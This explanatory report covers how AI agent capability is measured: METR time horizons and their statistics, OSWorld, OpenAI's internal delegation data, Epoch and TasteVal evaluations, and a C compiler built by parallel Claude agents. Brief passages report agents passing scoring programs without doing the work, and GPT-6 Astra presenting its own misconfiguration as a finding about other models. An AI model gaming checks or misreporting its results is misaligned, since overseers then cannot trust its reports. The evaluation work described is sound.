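The optimistic claims come mainly from short tasks and product launches. XLANG Lab acknowledged that Opus 4.8's 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified could suggest that desktop computer use was largely solved by May, but disputed that conclusion. The near-perfect scores in the December office test support a similarly optimistic conclusion about common office programs. In its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said that the model handled "the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked the model's computer use to the start of an era of artificial general intelligence.

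XLANG Lab's opposite conclusion, that agents are "still far from professional-level computer use", is based on how often they fully complete the long tasks. That was fair when the best score was 20.6%, but it quickly became outdated. By early September, the best score had risen to between 32% and 42%, depending on whether one counts Anthropic's modified run. Speed is no longer an obvious weakness either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation that accounted for response delays, while a skilled person would need a median of 1.6 hours.

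Each claim is roughly right about the tasks behind it. Agents are close to reliably operating a familiar program to carry out a clear request, though they occasionally misread a number. They are not close to reliably finishing jobs of an hour or more, where they have to find some of the requirements themselves and keep up with changes. Computer use as a whole is therefore not solved, but calling it far from solved understates how useful a mostly complete expense claim can be to someone willing to check it.

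Simular, whose agent combines a neural network with hand-written logic, reports spending $15.70 per task and fully completing 28.3% of them. That is about $56 per fully completed task, compared with about $350 for Opus 4.8 at launch. Neither figure includes the cost of the time a person must spend checking which tasks were fully completed.

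## METR's time horizon: measuring agents by the length of the task

OSWorld 2.0 sets agents a fixed collection of jobs and counts how many they finish. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead reports how long a job can be before an agent fails at it half the time, which is called the agent's 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to express what AI systems can do in terms of human work. METR's chart of horizons against release dates is now some of the most widely cited evidence on the speed of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians who reanalysed the data, say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the chart helped to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

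### From timed people to a fitted curve

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest tasks require little more than looking up a fact, while harder ones involve writing a function or training a classifier. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

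METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, typically about four per task, to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people need one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 3.3 hours.

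Agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a scaffold for the model using a small separate set of tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers look for attempts that satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them if necessary.

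The last step is to fit a curve to the results. For each agent, METR assumes that

ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β · log₂ *t*.

Here *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds at it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so it is zero when success and failure are equally likely. α sets the agent's general ability, and β sets how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from one hour to two reduces the odds by the same proportion as going from ten hours to twenty. METR reduces the weight of large families of similar tasks so that they do not dominate the fit.

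The horizon at a success rate *q* is the task length at which the curve crosses that rate:

*H*(*q*) = 2^( (α − ln( *q* / (1 − *q*) )) / β ).

At a 50% success rate, the logarithm is zero and the horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the logarithm is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, not the agent's. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

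METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a group of people could easily divide them up. Solving them all therefore does not lengthen an agent's time horizon. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### Claude Opus 4.6: half the time at 14.5 hours, four times in five at one

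In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. These two points determine the curve. With *t* in hours, α is about 1.39 and β about 0.36, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.70. The odds are 4 to 1 for a one-hour task, 2.8 to 1 for a two-hour task and 1 to 1 for a 14.5-hour task.

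The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simpler model of such results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

*p* = 2^( −*t* / *H*₅₀ ),

where *H*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, or half-life. This is the same compounding of errors as in the calculation for OSWorld, but with units of time in place of steps. The 80% horizon should be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times the half-life. For Opus 4.6 that is about 4.7 hours, more than four times METR's estimate.

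The table compares the two curves.

| Human time for the task | Success rate on a curve fitted to METR's two estimates | Success rate with a constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 95% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 83% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 68% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 29 hours | 41% | 25% |

METR's estimates imply that Opus 4.6 failed more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and succeeded more often on very long ones. The most likely explanation is that tasks that take people the same amount of time differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

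Differences of this kind flatten the curve even if the chance of failure is constant within each task. If an agent had a half-life of 100 hours on half of the tasks and two hours on the other half, its overall 50% horizon would be about 8 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.4 hours. The ratio is nearly 6, whereas a single failure rate always gives 3.1. This is because the agent fails most of the tasks with the two-hour half-life once they are more than a few hours long, but still completes most of the others at much greater lengths. Errors in the recorded human times would also flatten the curve, since some tasks recorded as long would really be short.

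METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 has since come down. In March METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that pulls fitted numbers towards zero and can make a curve too flat. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would then be 3.9 hours, almost four times the earlier estimate of one hour.

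Part of the remaining gap may come from fitting a separate slope to each model. A METR researcher tried using the same slope, β, for all models, which makes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons the same for every model. Nguyen and Fithian tested both approaches on results left out of the fit, and the shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. The exact ratio for Opus 4.6 is therefore less reliable than the general finding that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

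For anyone delegating work, the 80% horizon is usually the more relevant figure, and even that allows one failure in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The estimate would also depend heavily on which of the two curves above is used. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes, while the fitted curve would give about seven seconds, which should not be taken literally.

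### A doubling time that has itself shortened

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have increased since 2024. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models they tested, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. They attributed the rise mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools. A longer horizon is thus evidence of several abilities, but does not show how much an agent plans ahead.

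Later estimates confirmed that progress had sped up. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), released in January, still put the doubling time over the whole period at 196 days, but put it at about 131 days for models released after 2023. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 6.9. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on 20 November that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

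Even people close to the work have found the growth in time horizons hard to predict. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The longest measured at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. By early March Cotra expected the best horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software task METR uses, if anyone could measure it.

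The exponential trend is an observation with no theory behind it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth, and they point out that the method does not build it in, because release dates are not used to calculate the horizons. In 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has also seen no sign of the slowdown that would mark the upper half of an S-shaped curve. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so the data so far cannot show where growth would level off.

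Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI systems rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took much more improvement. Some of the earlier models' apparent gains, such as from 4 minutes to 15, may reflect quite small improvements. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the straight line that METR assumes, so the objection applies less to the recent part of the trend.

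### Too few tasks at the long end

Time horizon estimates have become less precise as the horizons have grown. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is barely above the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the size of the improvement between the two models was unclear from the chart alone.

The reason is that the test contains few tasks long enough for the best agents to fail. Cotra counted 19 that METR expected to take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. To find the task length at which success falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. With so few long tasks, a handful of outcomes can move the estimate by many hours, and small choices in the analysis have large effects. For example, the March correction changed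 the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, says that contractors finished most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, and that even the enlarged task set was nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, two other models from the first half of the year. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it.

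In its November update, METR added tasks that it expects to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The results continued along an exponential path for some abilities. Much longer tasks make it possible to tell strong models apart again, but they also bring back the difficulty of measuring how long people take, because few organisations can pay several professionals to spend weeks on the same piece of work.

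### Human times that nobody measured

METR had no usable measurement of human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this happened more often with long tasks. The time horizons reported for the best models therefore depend disproportionately on educated guesses.

The measured times are also flawed, because METR averages only successful attempts and treats the result as exact. People who gave up or got the wrong answer would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to roughly 15 to 18.

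A systematic error in METR's recorded times could matter more. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as people's speeds typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting any other uncertainty.

These errors affect the trend much less. If every recorded human time were twice the true value, every horizon would be too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend could still be biased if METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easy ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. This has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has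 asked METR for the data needed to check it.

A statement such as "the horizon has doubled twice since last year" is therefore better supported than any particular number of hours. But readers who want to know what they can safely give an agent to do have to rely on the less well-supported estimate in hours.

### Tasks that a program can score

METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. This makes the test fair and repeatable but also unrepresentative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work, even within computer science. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that imply far shorter horizons on the companies' own tasks.

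Tasks that can be scored automatically also suit current training methods, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Ord noted in 2025 that all of METR's tasks were of this kind, so agents may be improving fastest on the tasks METR can measure. A study by Epoch AI supports this suspicion. Epoch found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

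METR accepts most of this criticism. Its 2025 paper already reported that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their output as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Code can pass every test and still be unsuitable for the project it belongs to. METR mainly defends the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the lengths of the horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, perhaps from minutes in one field to days in another.

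The desktop tests suggest how large such differences can be. Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, fully completed none of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a skilled person more than 163 minutes. A 12-hour horizon in software evidently did not indicate how long an agent could be trusted with office work such as an expense claim. Stricter scoring explains part of the difference, but the OSWorld tasks also contain more of the complications that METR's tasks leave out, such as requirements that change partway through.

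The more open-ended tasks in METR's November update partly address this objection, and models did much worse on those that called for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said much more work was needed, Newsroom America reports. Such tasks create a new problem for the method, because the curve requires each attempt to be clearly a success or a failure.

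### Contractors as the standard of comparison

The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are unfamiliar with the work and start each task with only the written instructions. An engineer who has maintained the same program for years would often finish sooner, because they already know where things are and what others have tried.

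METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take an expert. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. On this reading, an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do about half of the well-specified software jobs that would take a newcomer a day, though an experienced colleague might finish some of those jobs in a morning.

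The comparison is still fair to the agents in one respect, because they also start without background knowledge. A contractor is usually more productive in the second month on a project than in the first, but the test does not measure whether an agent could likewise acquire background knowledge on the job, because each attempt starts from scratch.

Using contractors makes tasks look longer than they would be for an expert familiar with the work, while omitting failed attempts makes them look shorter than they are for contractors. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

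### Whether a month-long task exists

METR responds to saturation by building longer tasks, but length may stop being a good measure of difficulty. Cotra argues that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people couldn't usefully split the repair of one failing test, because each action depends on the result of the last. A simple browser game that takes a day to build is somewhat easier to divide, though its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project usually benefits from having a design document and different people working on different components.

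If so, many month-long projects resemble the 1,000 mathematics problems that METR does not count as one task. An agent that could reliably handle two weeks' work might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that written records do not capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that workers don't need this understanding might be a two-month task.

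An agent's time horizon also depends on how precisely the work is specified. Cotra thought that agents in March already had horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks with extremely detailed specifications, while the same models struggled with some of METR's tasks of a day or less. A detailed specification removes many interdependent decisions and lets the agent check each part as it goes.

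One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. A project that 20 people could finish in a week would then count as a week-long task, even if it contained several months of work for one person. A proof that one mathematician could find only after a year of thought would still count as a year-long task, because adding people might not speed it up.

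## Research work handed to agents inside AI laboratories

METR's critics ask how far results on tidy, automatically scored tasks apply to ordinary work. AI companies have some of the best evidence, because their own researchers give agents work all day. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

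Agents therefore failed or needed a person's help on more than half of the tasks that would take a researcher a morning. Yet METR had already estimated in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours.

### How OpenAI sampled, timed and judged the tasks

The tasks come from OpenAI research staff's everyday sessions with coding agents. The company explained its approach in a September post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). In the post, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most of their use of agents.

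OpenAI sorted tasks by an estimate of how long each would take a person, without timing people doing the same work, and an AI agent classified the attempts as successes or failures. The September analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October, so those figures are not a continuation of the September series.

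An AI judge may accept work that only looks finished, as ByteDance's judge did when grading web tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also makes the agents look more capable, because it removes the open-ended work that is hardest to judge.

In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the low success rates without help only because the intern is defined as working under human direction.

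Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This code runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users. It has to be fast as well as correct, and a change in one part can slow down or break another.

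### How choices about delegation affect the trend

A rising success rate can mean that agents have improved or that people have learned which tasks to give them. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, and agents did not improve at either. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would still rise from 30% to 47%.

According to OpenAI's September data, researchers used agents for more of every kind of work between January and August, with notable growth in monitoring runs and technical help. They also began to delegate higher-level and longer tasks. The two-to-four-hour jobs they handed over in October may have been harder than those in March, in which case the reported trend understates the improvement.

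OpenAI warned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. Testing the March and October agents on the same sample of tasks would isolate them. Scores on tests with largely fixed tasks, such as OSWorld 2.0, rose substantially during the same year, so better models almost certainly explain part of the rise in OpenAI's figures, though the internal data cannot show how much.

### Naam's case against the benchmark extrapolations

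Naam argues that such internal data contradict the most influential forecasts of AI progress. Naam compares the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmark results would predict. The Google figures come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The prediction converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, into an estimated METR horizon. For the best model available on 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the same models are used on both sides of the comparison. The forecast in the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114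 times Google's.

OpenAI's published success rates provide a rough check on the 12-minute figure. The table applies METR's curve to those rates, treating the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each band's endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
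| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's, although two points are little basis for a curve, and the 80% horizon is far below the shorter band. Naam's second claim is that the internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. In the table, it hardly grew at 80% success but doubled about every five months at 50%, not far from the 131-day doubling time METR measured on its own tasks. Agents seem to have become much better at finishing long jobs some of the time, while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

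The predicted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is less certain, because METR never measured it. METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 was about one hour. If that had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about three hours by September, which is 15 times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133 times. A 15-fold gap still matters to anyone who relies on the benchmarks, but most of Naam's largest ratio comes from the method of extrapolation.

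OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. The outlet adds that people disagree about how to interpret this.

### Replies to Naam

Part of the gap comes from different standards of success. METR leaves an agent alone until the attempt ends, but an OpenAI researcher can step in at any time, perhaps because the agent is going wrong or the researcher has thought of a better approach. The attempt then no longer counts as unaided, even if the agent would have finished the original job alone.

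The two sets of human times may also differ, because METR times newcomers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code and works three times as fast, that difference in speed would account for a factor of three.

Real requests can also be impossible, for example if a researcher asks an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to analyse data it has no permission to open. Such failures have a large effect on the 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent would fail some tasks at every length. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in both bands were impossible, success on the remaining tasks would be 57.5% and 43.75%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44. This correction is substantial but too small to close a 33-fold gap, or even a 15-fold one.

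Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model from any company with the internal results of two particular companies, but it cannot explain the matched ratios.

Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing the kind of detail OpenAI has. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's rate of unaided success.

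METR, which had much more access to Anthropic's data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

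The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reached a very different conclusion from Naam's, writing in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment could put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, less than a year away. Naam's evidence does not rule out a large speed-up, because an agent that often fails can still save its users a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot and discard. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which suggests that the agents were useful beyond 12 minutes.

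Unaided success matters more for judging whether agents could carry on the research alone. METR (2026) thought this unlikely, but was uncertain, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Owen (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI test.

### Judging work that no program can score

Research also requires decisions whose quality may not become clear for months, such as which question to study. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and people still set the priorities. Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks of this kind in METR's November update.

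In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. Presumably a design could pass the bar even if the researchers would not use it. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR (2026) had used a similar set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5.

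Models also have trouble choosing between research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models preferred the same proposals as experienced researchers in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Human researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, even though the team had kept only judgements they held with strong confidence and had let them discuss their disagreements first.

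A test like this has to use experts' opinions as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have led to the most valuable research. The low score shows that Fable 5's taste differed from the experts', but it is weaker evidence that its taste was bad.

### Epoch AI grades agents as it would grade its staff

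Epoch AI tried another way to measure work that is hard to score, by giving models its employees' tasks and grading the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described the first results in October. The tasks were in five categories and included graphic design and planning research projects. A score is the share of an employee's requirements that the work meets, and at 100% Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to a model.

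The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output text so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have checked the settings before interpreting so many empty answers.

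Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including two that had just come out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This gap raises doubts about Naam's method, which uses the index to predict how long a task a model can complete.

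On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own work would not reliably have helped. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already removed one basic charting task from the test in October because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Staff now partly automate that step.

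These standards come from one small organisation, whose graders have their own preferences. But they measure whether an employer would accept the work, which most benchmarks do not. Even with an average score of 82%, every piece of work could still need a person to find and fix its errors, as with the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments better than experts

A model has beaten human experts at choosing which experiments to run on a given research problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight new, open-ended tasks typical of advanced AI research. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. This continues until the model has used 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a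 model cannot score well just by writing better programs.

Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each as the standard. A model's multiplier measures its efficiency against that standard. If the expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it would match the result of 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did on average. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), so its lead could be slight or very large. Opus 5.5 had to beat the best expert on each task, which is harder than beating a typical one.

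The rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way, and double about every 14.6 months. Both can be true if scores rise quickly at first and then level off as a model runs more experiments. Once scores level off, a slightly better series of choices can reach the expert's score with far less computing, even though the final score is only a little higher.

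### Why the speed and clarity of feedback matter

Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. TasteVal fixes the problem in advance, so it tests only the choices made after that. Every task also has a score, so Opus 5.5 can see when an idea was poor and try something else, having lost some computing time.

An agent that designs a new evaluation gets no quick signal of whether the evaluation is useful. That may become clear only after researchers have run it on several models, argued about what it measures and seen whether it predicts anything, long after the agent's attempt has ended. Slow feedback also hampers training, because people cannot review the millions of evaluation designs that reinforcement learning might need. An agent can therefore be better than experts at making progress towards a stated target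 and still be poor at choosing the target.

Fast feedback is not enough if its meaning is unclear. GPT-6 Astra got immediate feedback that 22% of its runs had returned nothing, but that figure was not enough to determine whether the models or the experiment was the cause. In TasteVal, a higher score is always better, whereas in most real research someone first has to decide what a result is evidence of.

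However, feedback is not the only thing that affects agents' success, so they may not master every task that a program can score. Programmers can usually test inference code and measure its speed within minutes, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded at only a quarter of that work without help. Such code may be hard for other reasons, such as the number of interacting parts or the cost of testing it on the hardware that will run it.

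It's also unclear how long people will keep their advantage in judgement. OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November post criticised their agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

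## A compiler written by a team of agents

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for two weeks, had written a C compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and cost just under $20,000 to produce. Cotra lists it among the very precisely specified tasks that would take people many weeks or months. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, still failed or needed help on most half-day research tasks in October. Much of the difference comes from the tests that Carlini gave the agents.

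### Sixteen agents and one shared repository

Ordinary coding agents do part of a long job and then wait for a person to reply. Carlini removed the wait with a short program that started a new session whenever the previous one ended. The program was written to repeat indefinitely, although one agent accidentally shut down its own loop. Every session began with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of the work, choose what to do next and continue until the result was perfect.

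The agents shared a repository, a store of code that records every change. Each session went roughly as follows:

1. The agent claims a task by adding a text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control system Git forces the second to choose another.
2. It works on its own copy of the code.
3. It merges in the other agents' changes, uploads its own and deletes the claim.
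4. The loop starts a new session with an empty context window.

No agent managed the others, and the agents could not message one another. They relied on notes in the repository about the project's current state, and an agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

The work took nearly 2,000 sessions. The average session cost about $10, produced 70,000 tokens of output and accounted for about 50 lines of the finished compiler. The project lasted two weeks, but even if all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours.

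### Who did the planning

| Part of the work | What Carlini supplied | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A C compiler written in Rust that could build Linux for several types of processor | Nothing |
| Design | A few requirements, such as an intermediate form of the code that allows repeated optimisation | Most of the program's structure |
| Order of work | The restart loop and the claiming system | Which problem to work on next |
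| Roles | Specialists for duplicate code, speed, efficient output, design and documentation | How to do each job |
| Checking | Test suites, build scripts and a reference compiler | What a failure meant and how to fix it |

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Because the agents had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could recognise anything it had broken, and the samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

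The agents mostly took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, which needs less foresight than the compiler's size suggests, though they also had to design a large program whose parts worked together. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. *22nd February 2026* (Willison, 2026) reports Lattner's view that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

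### How tests turn one long task into many short ones

The earlier formula for compounding errors shows why tests matter so much. Suppose a project needs *n* steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*. If a test follows every *k* steps, and the agent redoes any piece that fails, the expected total is

*n* / *p*ᵏ steps.

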